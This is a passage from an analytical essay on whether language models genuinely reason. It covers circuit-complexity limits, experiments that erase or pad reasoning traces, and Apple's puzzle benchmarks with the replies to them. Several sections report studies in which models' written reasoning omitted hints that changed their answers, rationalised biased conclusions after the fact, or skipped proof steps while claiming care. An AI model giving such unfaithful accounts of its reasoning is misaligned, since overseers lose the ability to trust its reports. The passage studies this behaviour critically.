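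The example combines factual knowledge about weight with physical knowledge of lifting. A model can learn from text that weight depends on mass, and that a solid 10-centimetre cube of lead weighs about 11 kilograms while a much larger empty cardboard box weighs perhaps one. It can then work out which is easier to lift. It doesn't know what the effort feels like or how to adjust its grip, but only a robot would need that knowledge, not a system solving a physics problem. Subasioglu and Subasioglu partly accept this, because people learn a great deal second-hand, as when a child learns from a warning not to touch the stove. They therefore claim only that knowledge without any physical experience is poorer in certain respects, and they allow that a system could have all the other parts of their framework without such experience. Their account therefore doesn't make grounding a condition for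 reasoning.

LeCun supports a related argument with a calculation. A large language model trains on about 3 × 10¹³ tokens of 3 bytes each. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, with some 2 million optic nerve fibres each carrying about one byte per second:

3 × 10¹³ × 3 ≈ 0.9 × 10¹⁴ bytes of text

16,000 × 3,600 × 2 × 10⁶ ≈ 1.15 × 10¹⁴ bytes of vision

The child has therefore received slightly more data from vision alone than the model has from its training text, which would take a person 400,000 years to read. IBM's *Tech leaders eye world models as link to smarter AI* quotes LeCun's conclusion that training on text alone will never produce human-level intelligence.

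Counting bytes is a poor way to show that human-level intelligence needs sensory data. Successive moments of vision are mostly the same, so a byte from the optic nerve may carry far less new information than a byte of text. Blind children also learn to reason without any of the visual data in the calculation. LeCun reasonably says that they get their data through touch, but that suggests some contact with the world is important, not the number of bytes. The argument is also about human-level intelligence in general, including physical skill, and doesn't show that a system needs a body to do mathematics or write software.

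Some systems now meet the standard that Subasioglu and Subasioglu set, which is a shared representation of at least two kinds of input, one of them acquired through the system's own actions. They cite robotics models such as RT-2 and π0. They say that leading multimodal language models do not meet it, because these only observe the images and other data they learn from. But they also accept experience in a sufficiently advanced virtual environment, which makes the distinction less sharp. A coding agent that runs a program during training and learns from the error message is acting and observing the consequences, though not in the physical world.

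### Can the list ever end?

The best reply to all these arguments is that whenever developers supply one missing part, critics can name another, so no machine will ever qualify. *From Mimicry to True Intelligence* shows why people make this complaint. When models began to reason without instructions, its requirement became thought between queries. Subasioglu and Subasioglu also used to criticise multimodal systems for attaching vision to a finished language model. They now grant that the strongest models learn several kinds of input together, and ask instead for distinct specialist modules that influence one another.

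Revising a list isn't dishonest in itself. These authors say openly which objections no longer hold, and repeating a refuted objection would be worse. The complaint is fair when a critic stays just as confident after the evidence has gone. If dependence on prompts was a reason to think models merely imitate deliberation, losing that reason should make the conclusion less certain. Yet Subasioglu and Subasioglu still call most current AI systems powerful System 1 engines. The complaint is also fair when the only argument for a new requirement is that people meet it and machines don't.

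It is unfair to accuse Bengio and LeCun of changing their standards as models improve, even if they are wrong about what cognition requires. They asked for causal structure and planning years before reasoning models appeared, and their reasons don't depend on what current systems happen to lack.

Subasioglu and Subasioglu also scored four kinds of system against their list, using published descriptions. They marked a case "partial" when the descriptions left them uncertain. Soar and LIDA are older designs built to model human cognition.

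| Component | Leading language model | Robotics model | Soar | LIDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception combined with action | No | Yes | Partial | Partial |
| Basic drives of its own | No | No | No | Partial |
| Knowledge it can revise piece by piece | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Specialist modules that influence one another | Partial | Partial | Yes | Yes |
| Central control and self-monitoring | Partial | No | Yes | Yes |
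| Level out of 5 | 1 at most | 1 to 2 | 3 | 3 |

The language model should arguably score zero under Subasioglu and Subasioglu's rules, because specialist modules count only alongside the first or third component, and the model has neither. They admit that Soar can't do what a leading language model does, and conclude that capability and cognitive architecture no longer go together. But one could just as well conclude that much of what people call intelligence doesn't need these components, at least as the list describes them.

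The list of five components does at least come with tests, such as whether a system can revise one piece of knowledge without retraining. The earlier version treated a system with all five as practically equivalent to True Intelligence, but the later one presents them only as necessary and leaves open whether they are enough.

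## Does the written reasoning produce the answer?

A model that writes "2x = 0.10" and then answers 5 cents may have used that line to get the answer, or it may have already reached 5 cents and written the line because solutions usually contain one. Several arguments for machine cognition only work if models at least sometimes use what they write to get the answer. Theorists have argued that a model can't solve some problems without writing anything down. Experimenters have altered models' written reasoning and found that much of the text has little effect on the answer. These two sets of results mostly concern different kinds of problem, so they conflict less than they appear to.

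### Five cups and many swaps

A forward pass has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps it can carry out when each step needs the result of the one before. A longer question gives the network more tokens to process in parallel, but it doesn't add layers.

Suppose five cups, A to E, stand in a row, and someone swaps the cups in two positions at a time.

| Positions swapped | Row afterwards |
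|---|---|
| (start) | A B C D E |
| 1 and 3 | C B A D E |
| 3 and 5 | C B E D A |
| 2 and 4 | C D E B A |
| 1 and 5 | A D E B C |
| 3 and 4 | A D B E C |

Cup A ends where it started. The order of the swaps matters, since reversing the first two would give E B A D C after two swaps instead of C B E D A. The task is easy for a model that writes out each row, because each new row depends only on the previous row and the next swap. A model that answers at once has to combine all the swaps within its layers, which it might manage for five swaps but probably not for five thousand.

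Some long sequences have a shortcut. If a light switch starts off and is flipped many times, it ends up on if the number of flips is odd, whatever their order. Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024), in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, use the light switch as their easy case and five balls that trade places as their hard one. Mathematicians know shortcuts for up to four objects but not for five. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) explains that any task in a large family of tracking problems can be converted into the five-object problem. Merrill and colleagues show that following chess moves or the variables in a computer program can be just as hard, and *Can Vision-Language Models Solve the Shell Game?* (2026) proves that the shell game can be too, once five objects are moving.

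The formal results compare a transformer to a circuit of simple logic gates. TC⁰ is the class of problems that circuits can solve with a fixed number of layers and a number of gates that grows no faster than a polynomial in the input length. These gates can take any number of inputs and can test whether most of them are on. NC¹ is the class of problems that circuits can solve with two-input gates and a number of layers that may grow with the logarithm of the input length. Most complexity theorists believe that NC¹ contains problems that TC⁰ doesn't, though nobody has proved it. The five-cup problem is among the hardest in NC¹, so if they are right, no transformer that answers in one pass can solve it for every number of swaps.

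Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, proved what a trace adds:

SIZE[T(n)] ⊆ CoT[T(n), log n, 1]

The left side is the set of problems of input length n that a circuit with about T(n) gates can solve. The right side is the set of problems that a transformer of fixed depth can solve after writing about T(n) tokens, even if its internal lists of numbers are only about log n long and it stores each number in a fixed number of bits. In the proof, each written token records the output of one gate, and the next pass looks up the two values that the next gate needs. A trace whose length is proportional to the number of swaps is therefore enough to track the cups. The claim that a model can't track them without the trace depends on the unproved belief about TC⁰ and NC¹. However, Li and colleagues don't need this assumption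 for models that round every intermediate result to a fixed number of bits, because these models can't even solve everything in TC⁰.

*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows that how much a reasoning trace helps depends on how fast its length grows as the question gets longer.

| Tokens written for a question of length n | What a transformer can solve | Conditions |
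|---|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ | None beyond the standard model of a transformer |
| About log n | At most the problems that need only logarithmic memory | No concrete problem is known where this helps |
| About n | Any tracking task with a fixed number of states, including the five cups | A slightly modified network; a real gain only if TC⁰ and NC¹ differ |
| A polynomial in n | Exactly the problems an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time | A slightly modified network |

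For 1,000 swaps, log n is only about 10, so a ten-token trace would add very little.

These results are about what some choice of parameters could achieve on questions of unlimited length. They don't show that training finds those parameters, or that a short puzzle like the bat and ball needs a trace at all. Li and colleagues therefore also trained small transformers on the five-object problem. Even shallow networks learned the task with a trace, but without one, accuracy was mostly around 20%, which is what guessing among five positions would give.

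The traces helped the networks by giving them earlier results as input, not simply by giving them more information to learn from. To check this, Li and colleagues trained other networks to predict the same intermediate results without being able to read them back. These networks had the same information to learn from but did worse.

### Erasing the trace

*Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) examines what a trained model can do without its trace. It defines a task's ceiling as the best accuracy that any circuit of fixed depth can reach on it. If someone replaces the trace with text that doesn't depend on it, such as filler or a repetition of the question, the model's accuracy can't exceed the ceiling, however the model was trained. On some tasks the ceiling is no better than chance.

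One such task is a version of the five-object problem that uses only the 60 arrangements reachable by an even number of swaps, so a guess is right about 1.7% of the time. The results closely match the theory's predictions. Small transformers that had learned to write traces solved the task at every length tested, from 8 to 128 moves. Erasing their traces reduced their accuracy to chance. Networks trained without traces handled short sequences but failed on longer ones, and adding layers increased the length at which they failed.

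He and colleagues also erased the traces of open reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters on competition and other mathematics problems. Accuracy fell by between 52 and 82 percentage points. This drop is harder to interpret because nobody knows the ceiling for these problems. A finished trace often states the answer, so erasing it may remove something the model only had to copy. When the researchers kept just the beginning of a trace, accuracy depended on how often that part already stated the answer. A model trained to always reason first may also do unusually badly when forced to answer without reasoning.

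Shuffling the sentences of a finished trace did no harm, while shuffling its individual tokens did as much damage as erasing it. The order of the steps still matters, because the model had already used it to write the sentences before they were shuffled. In the cups example, a reader could find the final row in a shuffled list if it were labeled, but nobody could have produced that row without going through the others.

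### Dots and irrelevant steps

Jacob Pfau and colleagues showed in 2024 that some models can use a row of dots in place of a written trace. One task was to decide whether a list contains three numbers that add up to zero, in arithmetic that wraps around like a clock. Small transformers trained on this task did better with the dots than without them.

Dots help here because the work can be done in parallel. Twelve numbers contain 220 different triples, and a network can check them all at once if it has enough positions to work in, which the dots provide. But dots can't store the result of one pass for the next to build on, because they are the same whatever the network has computed. He and colleagues' argument therefore implies that dots can't replace the written rows in the cup problem. Pfau's experiment shows that meaningless tokens can help, but not that they can replace meaningful ones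 in general.

Ordinary models get less from filler. *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time* (Jang, Yang and Augenstein, 2025) recounts that performance fell when Tamera Lanham and colleagues replaced a model's trace with dots in 2023. Jang, Yang and Augenstein inserted spaces, line breaks, full stops and similar tokens into the prompts of six or so open models, without training them to use the extra tokens. The smallest model, with 1.7 billion parameters, gained up to 12.4 percentage points on multiple-choice questions, and larger ones gained much less. With more than 1,024 filler tokens, accuracy almost always fell to between 20% and 30%, about what guessing among four options would give. The best gain also somewhat overstates the benefit, because the researchers tried six kinds of filler in amounts from 16 to 8,192 tokens, and the best of so many results is partly luck.

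In 2025, according to Quanta Magazine, Kambhampati's group trained a model to find a path through a maze, but replaced the correct reasoning traces in its training data with traces that were meaningful but incorrect or irrelevant to the problem. Accuracy didn't suffer. Another of the group's models, trained only on correct traces, sometimes wrote an invalid trace and then a correct solution.

These results are good evidence that a model can learn to solve a problem while its trace contributes nothing. They don't conflict with the cup argument, though, because the solution to a maze is itself a list of moves. The network can use each move it has written to find the next, so the answer can supply the intermediate steps that the trace was supposed to provide. The training in this experiment also made the trace useless, whereas training that rewards right answers to hard problems favors traces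 that carry useful results.

### What models leave out

Other experimenters leave the trace alone and change the question. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a professor's supposed opinion about the answer. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether the trace mentioned it. On average, Claude mentioned the hint 25% of the time and R1 39%, so most of these traces left out something that had affected the answer.

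People often conclude from this that the trace had nothing to do with the answer, which doesn't follow. Adding a hint h to the earlier formula for a question q, a trace c and an answer a gives:

P(a | q, h) = Σ_c P(c | q, h) · P(a | q, h, c)

A hint can act through either factor. It may make the model more likely to write a trace that favours option B, for example by making it more likely to include facts that support B. The trace then leads to the answer, although it never mentions why those facts were included. Alternatively, the hint may make the model answer B whatever the trace contains. A test that only checks whether the trace mentions the hint counts both cases as unfaithful. An account that omits an influence is incomplete, but the steps it reports may still have produced the answer.

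One could separate the cases by cutting a trace off before it states an answer, removing the hint from the question, and checking whether the model still answers B. If it does, the hint was influencing the answer through the trace.

Planted hints are also rather artificial. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) instead uses counterfactual experiments, which change something about a situation to see whether the model acts differently, and finds many unfaithful traces without planted hints. It also distinguishes traces that give an incorrect cause from traces that omit important parts of a decision. A trace of the second kind contains nothing false, but a reader can't use it to predict what the model will do.

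*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models contradict themselves on plainly worded questions. It used 4,834 pairs of questions of the form "Is X larger than Y?" and "Is Y larger than X?", where exactly one answer in each pair should be yes. Each model answered every question ten times. A pair counted as unfaithful only if the model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points, the model favoured yes or no across that whole type of question, and its errors fit that bias.

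In one example, Gemini 2.5 Flash was asked whether the Ajay River is south of Salar de Arizaro. It reasoned that India is in the northern hemisphere and Argentina in the southern, and correctly answered no. When asked whether Salar de Arizaro is south of the Ajay River, it wrote that places on different continents are not south of each other in any meaningful sense, and again answered no. Across 200 attempts at each question, it answered no to the first 99% of the time and to the second 63%.

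| Model | Pairs counted as unfaithful |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.49% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.54% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.37% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with up to 1,024 tokens of thinking | 0.04% |

The reasoning models did much better, and two unfaithful pairs out of 4,834 is close to none. These rates aren't comparable with the hint results, since Chen's group counted only answers that a hint had already changed. They also cover only one kind of failure, and only when it is consistent and large. More thinking didn't always help. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's unfaithfulness rate rose slightly when the researchers let it write up to 64,000 tokens, because it made up reasons for answers in cases where it had often declined to answer with a shorter limit.

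Arcuschin and colleagues call this pattern post-hoc rationalization but acknowledge that they haven't established what causes it. Changing the order of a question might change which facts the model recalls, and reasoning from those facts could then produce a wrong answer without any rationalization. However, in a median of 18% of the unfaithful pairs, the model used the same facts but argued differently. The researchers could also partly predict the model's lean towards yes or no from its activations before it wrote any reasoning. In those cases at least, the conclusion seems to have shaped the argument.

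They also found unjustified shortcuts in proofs. One problem from the Putnam, a university mathematics competition, is to find all positive whole numbers n for which the equation 2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ has a solution in positive whole numbers. Without its thinking mode, Claude 3.7 Sonnet tried one set of numbers for n = 2, found that it failed, and claimed to have examined the constraints carefully. It then gave the correct answer, that only n = 1 works, though nothing in the trace justifies it. When the researchers showed Claude the same step in a new conversation, it called the step plainly invalid. The model may have remembered the answer, worked it out in its activations or guessed. Thinking models took such shortcuts less often than non-thinking models from the same three developers.

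### Which steps matter

A trace can be partly useful and partly padding, so it makes sense to test it step by step. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, slightly change the numbers in one step, stop the model there and make it answer immediately. They then measure how far the change affects the model's confidence in the answer it would have given after its full trace. They do this once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps changed too. The score for a step s is the average size of the two effects:

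TTS(s) = ½ (|effect with earlier steps intact| + |effect with earlier steps changed|)

The first term measures whether the answer depends on the step when the earlier steps are intact, and the second measures whether the step can support the answer when they are unreliable. If changing a step lowers the model's confidence from 0.95 to 0.93 in the first case and from 0.40 to 0.10 in the second, the score is ½(0.02 + 0.30) = 0.16. Judged by the intact trace alone, the step would have seemed almost useless, because an earlier step contained the same information.

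Zhao and colleagues call a step decorative if it scores 0.005 or less. On a standard set of mathematics problems, nearly 60% of steps were decorative in Qwen3.6-35B, about 35% in Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30% in Nemotron3-Super-120B. Some decorative steps were self-checks. In one case, the researchers changed the earlier numbers and left a correct check in place, but the model did not use the check and gave the wrong answer.

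I would not read the figures as the share of steps that models could have skipped.

The model has to answer right after the step, so the score doesn't include any effect the step would have had on later steps. Writing "Let the ball cost x" barely improves an immediate guess, but it lets the model write the equation. Later steps tend to score higher, as we would expect if early steps mainly prepare for them.

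Deleting steps is a better test of whether they are padding. When the researchers removed the lowest-scoring half of the steps from finished traces, the model mostly kept its accuracy, but accuracy fell quickly when they removed the highest-scoring steps. They then trained a smaller Nemotron model on 300 shortened traces. It still got 88% of the problems right, so at least some of the deleted steps weren't needed to write the remaining ones either. Length fell by a third, from 732 tokens to 488 in the paper's table, rather than by the 66% stated in its text.

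On ordinary benchmark problems, then, much of a trace has little effect on the answer, which depends mostly on a minority of the steps. This is compatible with deliberate reasoning, since a person's rough working also contains repetitions and checks that change nothing. It is a serious problem only for the claim that every line of a trace is a thought that helps produce the answer.

### Stored state or hidden reasoning

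*State over Tokens* (Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) uses an analogy to show how text can contribute to an answer without explaining it. A person is solving a problem on a whiteboard, but her memory is wiped every ten seconds. In each interval she can read the board and add one word. She will write down results she needs later, but not the mental arithmetic behind them, and she may use abbreviations that nobody else understands. Levy and colleagues think a reasoning trace is like the board, because the model has no other memory between passes. Implementations keep earlier activations to save time, but these contain nothing the model couldn't recompute from the text.

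Levy and colleagues illustrate the idea with the Catalan numbers, a sequence that begins 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. A program can calculate each number from those before it, and the 42 comes from

1×14 + 1×5 + 2×2 + 5×1 + 14×1 = 42

The list shows the results but not this sum, so it doesn't explain how the program got 42. A program could also write down only every second number and recompute the rest. Or it could add 10 to every number it stores and subtract 10 whenever it reads one. Its list would then be 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52, which would mislead a reader but still work for the program.

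This account is helpful because it explains how erasing a trace can ruin the answer even though the trace leaves out much of what produced it. But Levy and colleagues go too far in saying without qualification that reasoning tokens are not a faithful explanation. Arcuschin's group found that most responses were faithful by its measure. The tokens could in principle be a private code, but models learn from human text, in which "5" usually means 5, and Levy and colleagues argue for such codes mostly by analogy. In the cup problem, the written rows are both the stored state and a readable record of where the cups are.

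Calling the trace "state" also doesn't settle whether the model reasons. Someone who solves the whiteboard problem is reasoning, although an observer would see only part of the reasoning. If a model stores "2x = 0.10" and a later pass uses it to get 5 cents, that equation is the kind of intermediate result the functionalist's argument requires.

Wang (2026), in *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought*, attributes more of the reasoning to processes that the written text doesn't show. He compares three hypotheses: that reasoning takes place mainly in the model's activations, that it takes place mainly in the written text, and that the gains in performance come mostly from extra computation in any form. He argues that most experiments can't distinguish them, because asking for a written trace changes the activations, the text and the amount of computation at once. A fair test would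 hold the amount of computation fixed and change only what the text means or only what the activations contain.

He thinks existing evidence favours the hypothesis about the activations. In some reasoning models, researchers can tell from the activations whether an answer will be correct before the model has finished writing it out, and can stop the trace early with little or no loss of accuracy. Researchers have also improved reasoning by adjusting a few internal features, without asking for a trace. The hypothesis about extra computation explains why dots sometimes help, but not why particular internal features matter so much. The hypothesis about the text doesn't easily explain traces that leave out important influences.

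Wang presents latent reasoning as a default assumption and accepts that visible steps can matter more when a task requires them. This exception is more important than his paper's title suggests. In an ordinary transformer, activations at one position can draw only on lower layers at earlier positions, so the network can't carry out an indefinitely long series of dependent steps in its activations alone. If the series is long enough, the model has to write out intermediate results and read them back. Models with a different design, which feed their own activations back as input for as many rounds as the problem needs, could avoid this.

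The process needs both the activations and the text, so the dispute is partly about where to draw the line between them. The activations turn one row of cups into the next, and the text carries that row to the next pass. When the model could answer a question in one pass, the activations alone may produce the answer, with the trace only accompanying it.

### People misreport their reasons too

In 1977, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people often can't report what caused their own choices. In one of their studies, they asked shoppers to pick the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. Shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when they were asked about it directly, nearly everyone denied that it had played any part.

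In another study, people who had memorised the words "ocean" and "moon" were more likely to name Tide when asked for a detergent. They explained that it was the best-known brand, or that their mother used it. Nisbett and Wilson thought such explanations come from general beliefs about why people choose things, not from observing their own minds. Evans and Wason reached a similar conclusion from a card task in which people chose the cards mentioned in the rule and then justified their choices by appealing to logic.

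Hints affect models in much the same way. The hint changes the answer, but the accompanying explanation gives only respectable reasons. Nobody concludes that the shoppers had no minds, so an unfaithful trace can't by itself show that a model has no cognition. It doesn't show that the model has any, either, because a model trained on human writing has seen many explanations that cite quality rather than shelf position, and it could have picked up the style without anything like the process that produced it in people.

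The comparison is also limited because the shoppers gave their reasons after choosing, whereas a model writes its trace before answering and can use it. For problems like the cups, the closer human comparison is someone doing long multiplication on paper. If somebody secretly changes a digit she carried, her answer will be wrong, however well she can explain her method.

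## Does the reasoning hold up on unfamiliar problems?

Someone who knows long multiplication can multiply numbers she has never seen together, while someone who has only memorised a list of products can't. Unfamiliar problems should help distinguish the main views of language models in the same way. If Kambhampati's account of approximate retrieval is right, models should do worse as problems move away from their training material. If models have learned general procedures, unfamiliarity should cause little more than occasional slips.

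Problems can be unfamiliar in different ways. One may be longer than anything in training, another may combine known operations in a new order, and a third may have no known solution. A model could handle one kind and not another, so failure on very long puzzles doesn't contradict success in research mathematics.

### Apple's puzzles

The best-known evidence of failure comes from *The Illusion of Thinking*, in which Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) tested reasoning models on puzzles whose difficulty they could control. They distrusted mathematics benchmarks because models may have seen the problems before. For example, people did better on the 2025 AIME than on the 2024 one, but models did worse, perhaps because some of the 2024 problems were in their training data.

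| Puzzle | Task | Fewest moves |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move n disks from the first of three pegs to the third, one at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one | 2^n − 1 |
| Checker Jumping | Make n red and n blue checkers change places along a line with one empty space, by sliding forward or jumping over one checker of the other colour | (n + 1)² − 1 |
| River Crossing | Ferry n actors and their n agents across a river in a small boat, never leaving an actor with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there | 11 for three pairs and a two-person boat |
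| Blocks World | Rearrange stacks of blocks by moving only the top ones | Roughly proportional to the number of blocks |

The researchers mainly compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without thinking, and DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, its counterpart without reasoning training. They also tested OpenAI's o3-mini, but could read the reasoning traces only for Claude and DeepSeek. Each model made 25 attempts at each problem size, with a limit of 64,000 tokens, and a simulator checked every move.

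On the easiest puzzles, the models without thinking did as well as the thinking models or better, and used fewer tokens. On puzzles of medium difficulty, the thinking models did better. On the hardest puzzles, accuracy fell to zero with or without thinking, although the thinking models reached zero at a higher level of difficulty. In the Tower of Hanoi, the thinking models began to fail at seven or eight disks.

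The thinking models also wrote longer traces as the puzzles got harder, but near the collapse they began to write less, even though most had much of their token limit left. The effect was strongest in o3-mini and weaker in Claude. Shojaee and colleagues see this as a limit on how far reasoning can scale. But a person who thinks a task is hopeless also stops early, so the drop in effort alone isn't evidence against reasoning.

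Claude's reasoning traces also changed with puzzle difficulty. On easy puzzles, Claude often found the right solution early and then went on exploring wrong ones. On medium puzzles, it found the right solution only after many wrong ones. On hard puzzles, it never found the right solution and often stuck to an early mistake.

Performance on one puzzle poorly predicted performance on another. Claude was almost perfect on the five-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 31 moves, but failed at River Crossing with three pairs, which takes 11, making its first illegal move as early as the fourth. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that larger River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web, which would fit the retrieval view. But the version with three pairs and a two-person boat is an old puzzle, usually told about jealous husbands and their wives, and its solution is easy to find. If unfamiliarity was the cause,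 the models may have failed to recognise a familiar problem with new characters, much as GPT-4 did when Kambhampati's group renamed the objects in Blocks World.

### What small slips can explain

To move n disks in the Tower of Hanoi, one moves the n − 1 smaller disks out of the way, moves the largest disk, and then moves the smaller ones back on top of it. The number of moves is therefore

T(n) = 2T(n − 1) + 1, with T(1) = 1, which gives T(n) = 2^n − 1

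The Tower of Hanoi puzzle with n disks takes at least 2^n − 1 moves, so ten disks take 1,023. Suppose a model knows the procedure but carries out each move correctly only with probability p, and never repairs a mistake. Its chance of completing the puzzle without an error is p^(2^n − 1).

| Disks | Moves | 99% per move | 99.9% per move | 99.99% per move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% | 99.7% |
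| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% | 97% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% | 90% |
| 12 | 4,095 | practically 0% | 2% | 66% |

If a model made each move in the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with 99.9% accuracy, its success rate would collapse between five and twelve disks, even though it had the right procedure throughout. Each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves, which roughly squares the chance of solving the puzzle.

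R1's results fit this pattern quite well. It solved eight disks in 18.2% of attempts and nine disks in none. If it slipped at a constant rate, we would expect it to solve nine disks about 3% of the time (0.182²), and 25 attempts would all fail more than 40% of the time. We can't tell from the collapse alone whether R1 lacked the algorithm or made small mistakes in following it.

The position of the first mistake suggests that the models made more errors per move on larger puzzles, even though no single move was harder. On eight disks, the models typically first went wrong around move 40 or 50, which suggests an error rate of about 2% per move. At that rate, a model would solve the five-disk puzzle, which takes 31 moves, only about half the time (0.98^31 ≈ 53%), yet Claude was almost perfect on it. Claude also got past 100 moves with ten disks but sometimes failed before move 50 with twelve.

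In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) found that a model can make errors more often as a task goes on, even when it is given the whole plan. They gave models a list that paired common five-letter words with numbers. At each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Almost all the models got the first turn right nearly every time. Yet Qwen3-32B, the best of those that answered without reasoning, fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns.

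To find out why, the researchers planted mistakes in the record of earlier turns. The more mistakes the record contained, the more the model made afterwards. This is plausibly because training teaches a model to continue a text in the same manner, mistakes included. Thinking models didn't have this weakness, so it can't fully explain why thinking models failed at Apple's puzzles.

If p is constant, the length of task that a model completes half the time is

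H = ln(0.5) / ln(p)

If errors are independent, a model with 99% accuracy per step has a 50% chance of completing 69 steps without a mistake. At 99.9% accuracy, it has the same chance of completing 693, so a gain of less than one percentage point makes the feasible task ten times longer. In the running-total task, V3 couldn't complete four steps in a single turn without a chain of thought, while R1 completed more than 100 and GPT-5 more than 2,100. Such large gains suggest that the limit reflects imperfect reliability more than a missing ability, although Kambhampati also expects training to raise the limit.

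Shojaee and colleagues tested whether the models failed because they hadn't found the solution. They put the Tower of Hanoi algorithm in the prompt, and the models still failed at about the same number of disks. This suggests that finding the algorithm wasn't the hard part. The models probably already knew it, since the puzzle is so famous, and repeating it would not prevent slips in carrying it out.

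The researchers replied by running the same test on Checker Jumping, a less familiar puzzle, and again found no improvement. However, the algorithm they supplied is a general backtracking search, in which the model tries every possible move and backs out of dead ends. It doesn't specify which move is right, so the model still has to find most of the solution itself. The second test is therefore weak evidence on whether models can follow a known solution.

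### The replies and the reruns

Most of the replies were about the tests. The most important correction came from Lawsen (2025) in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a comment whose acknowledgments credit Claude Opus with most of the writing. Lawsen pointed out that River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs if the boat holds only three people, but Apple had included such cases and counted them as failures.

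Lawsen also argued that long solutions run into output limits. A Hanoi move takes about 10 tokens to write, so 13 disks need about 82,000 tokens, more than Apple's limit. Some models wrote that they were stopping to keep the answer short. But the list for eight disks takes only about 2,550 tokens, and Lawsen concedes that the collapse usually comes well before the limit. On this account, the models gave up too early because they misjudged how much they could write. That might explain incomplete answers, but not illegal moves near the start.

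In Lawsen's own test, several models wrote a short program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks. He ran too few trials for firm statistics, but the models evidently had the algorithm in some form. A supporter of the retrieval view can answer that this program is in many textbooks, so a model could produce it from memory. Writing down an algorithm and following it for a thousand steps are separate abilities, and each side treats a different one as the real test of reasoning.

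Apple's revised paper drops the Tower of Hanoi above 12 disks and River Crossing from six pairs upwards. It describes the larger River Crossing puzzles as less suitable for testing planning, but they are impossible to solve. The revision does answer the objection about output limits, because the first errors come so early. It also reports that R1 still collapsed at a temperature of zero, at eight disks instead of nine, which rules out the random draw of tokens as the main cause. Slips are still possible at that setting, because the network can give its highest score to the wrong move.

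In *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"*, Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025) blamed an "agentic gap", meaning that the models had to write out every move when they would normally write a program and run it. Without tools, OpenAI's o4-mini failed at River Crossing with five pairs and a three-person boat, and sometimes declared solvable puzzles impossible. With a Python interpreter, it solved that puzzle by a systematic search. It then solved the puzzle with 20 pairs and a four-person boat, after simulating its first plan and finding that it didn't work. GPT-4o, which isn't a reasoning model, carried out a faulty plan for the same puzzle without noticing the error.

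The five-pair puzzle is better evidence that tools help than the 20-pair puzzle. With a four-person boat, two pairs can cross, one pair can bring the boat back, and they can repeat this until everyone is over, so 20 pairs are hardly more difficult than three. Shojaee and colleagues object that tools would defeat the purpose of the test, as a calculator would in an exam on integrating by hand. The objection is reasonable if the test is meant to show whether the model can carry out the steps itself. It is less convincing if the test is meant to show what the model understands, because o4-mini had to encode the puzzle correctly in its program and notice when a plan failed.

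Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, reran two of the puzzles on Gemini 2.5 Pro. To get round the output limit, they asked for only a few Hanoi moves at a time, starting each request from the position the last one had reached. The model still began to fail at around eight disks, so output length can't be the whole explanation. Two copies of the model working together did even worse, often moving disks back and forth within the rules but making no progress.

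The results on River Crossing were very different. When tested only on solvable cases, Gemini handled up to 100 pairs with a four-person boat. The 100-pair solution takes about 200 moves, so long solutions were evidently not the problem when the pattern was simple. Gemini also had little trouble with the two-person boat, so not all reasoning models of the time shared the early failure at three pairs. The hardest cases were four and five pairs with a three-person boat, where few sequences of moves work.

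A later experiment made the individual steps reliable. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, using fairly small models without reasoning. Each call to a model produced one move. The system repeated the call until one answer was k votes ahead of every other. If the right answer has probability p and there is only one rival, the right answer wins with probability

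1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

With p = 0.99 and k = 3, about one step in a million goes wrong, and the whole run succeeds about 34% of the time, compared with about 99% when k = 4. Voting works only when the right move is more likely than any wrong one, so the models' mistakes on single moves were mostly slips. But the researchers chose how to divide the task, and their software passed the position from one call to the next. The experiment is good evidence that language models can execute a long procedure with such help, but not that they would organise the work themselves.

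The models in these experiments date from 2025 or earlier. Bubeck told Quanta Magazine that models from GPT-5.5 onwards no longer have the problem. He gave no results for Apple's puzzles and said it would be interesting to revisit them, which suggests he had no rerun to cite. His claim is plausible because execution had already improved quickly, but a proper test would have to show where the first errors occur as well as how many puzzles the models solve. *LEAD* (2026) uses a suitable format for the Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping, because it shows whether a model chose the wrong move or recorded the move's result incorrectly.

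### Right answers from the wrong rule

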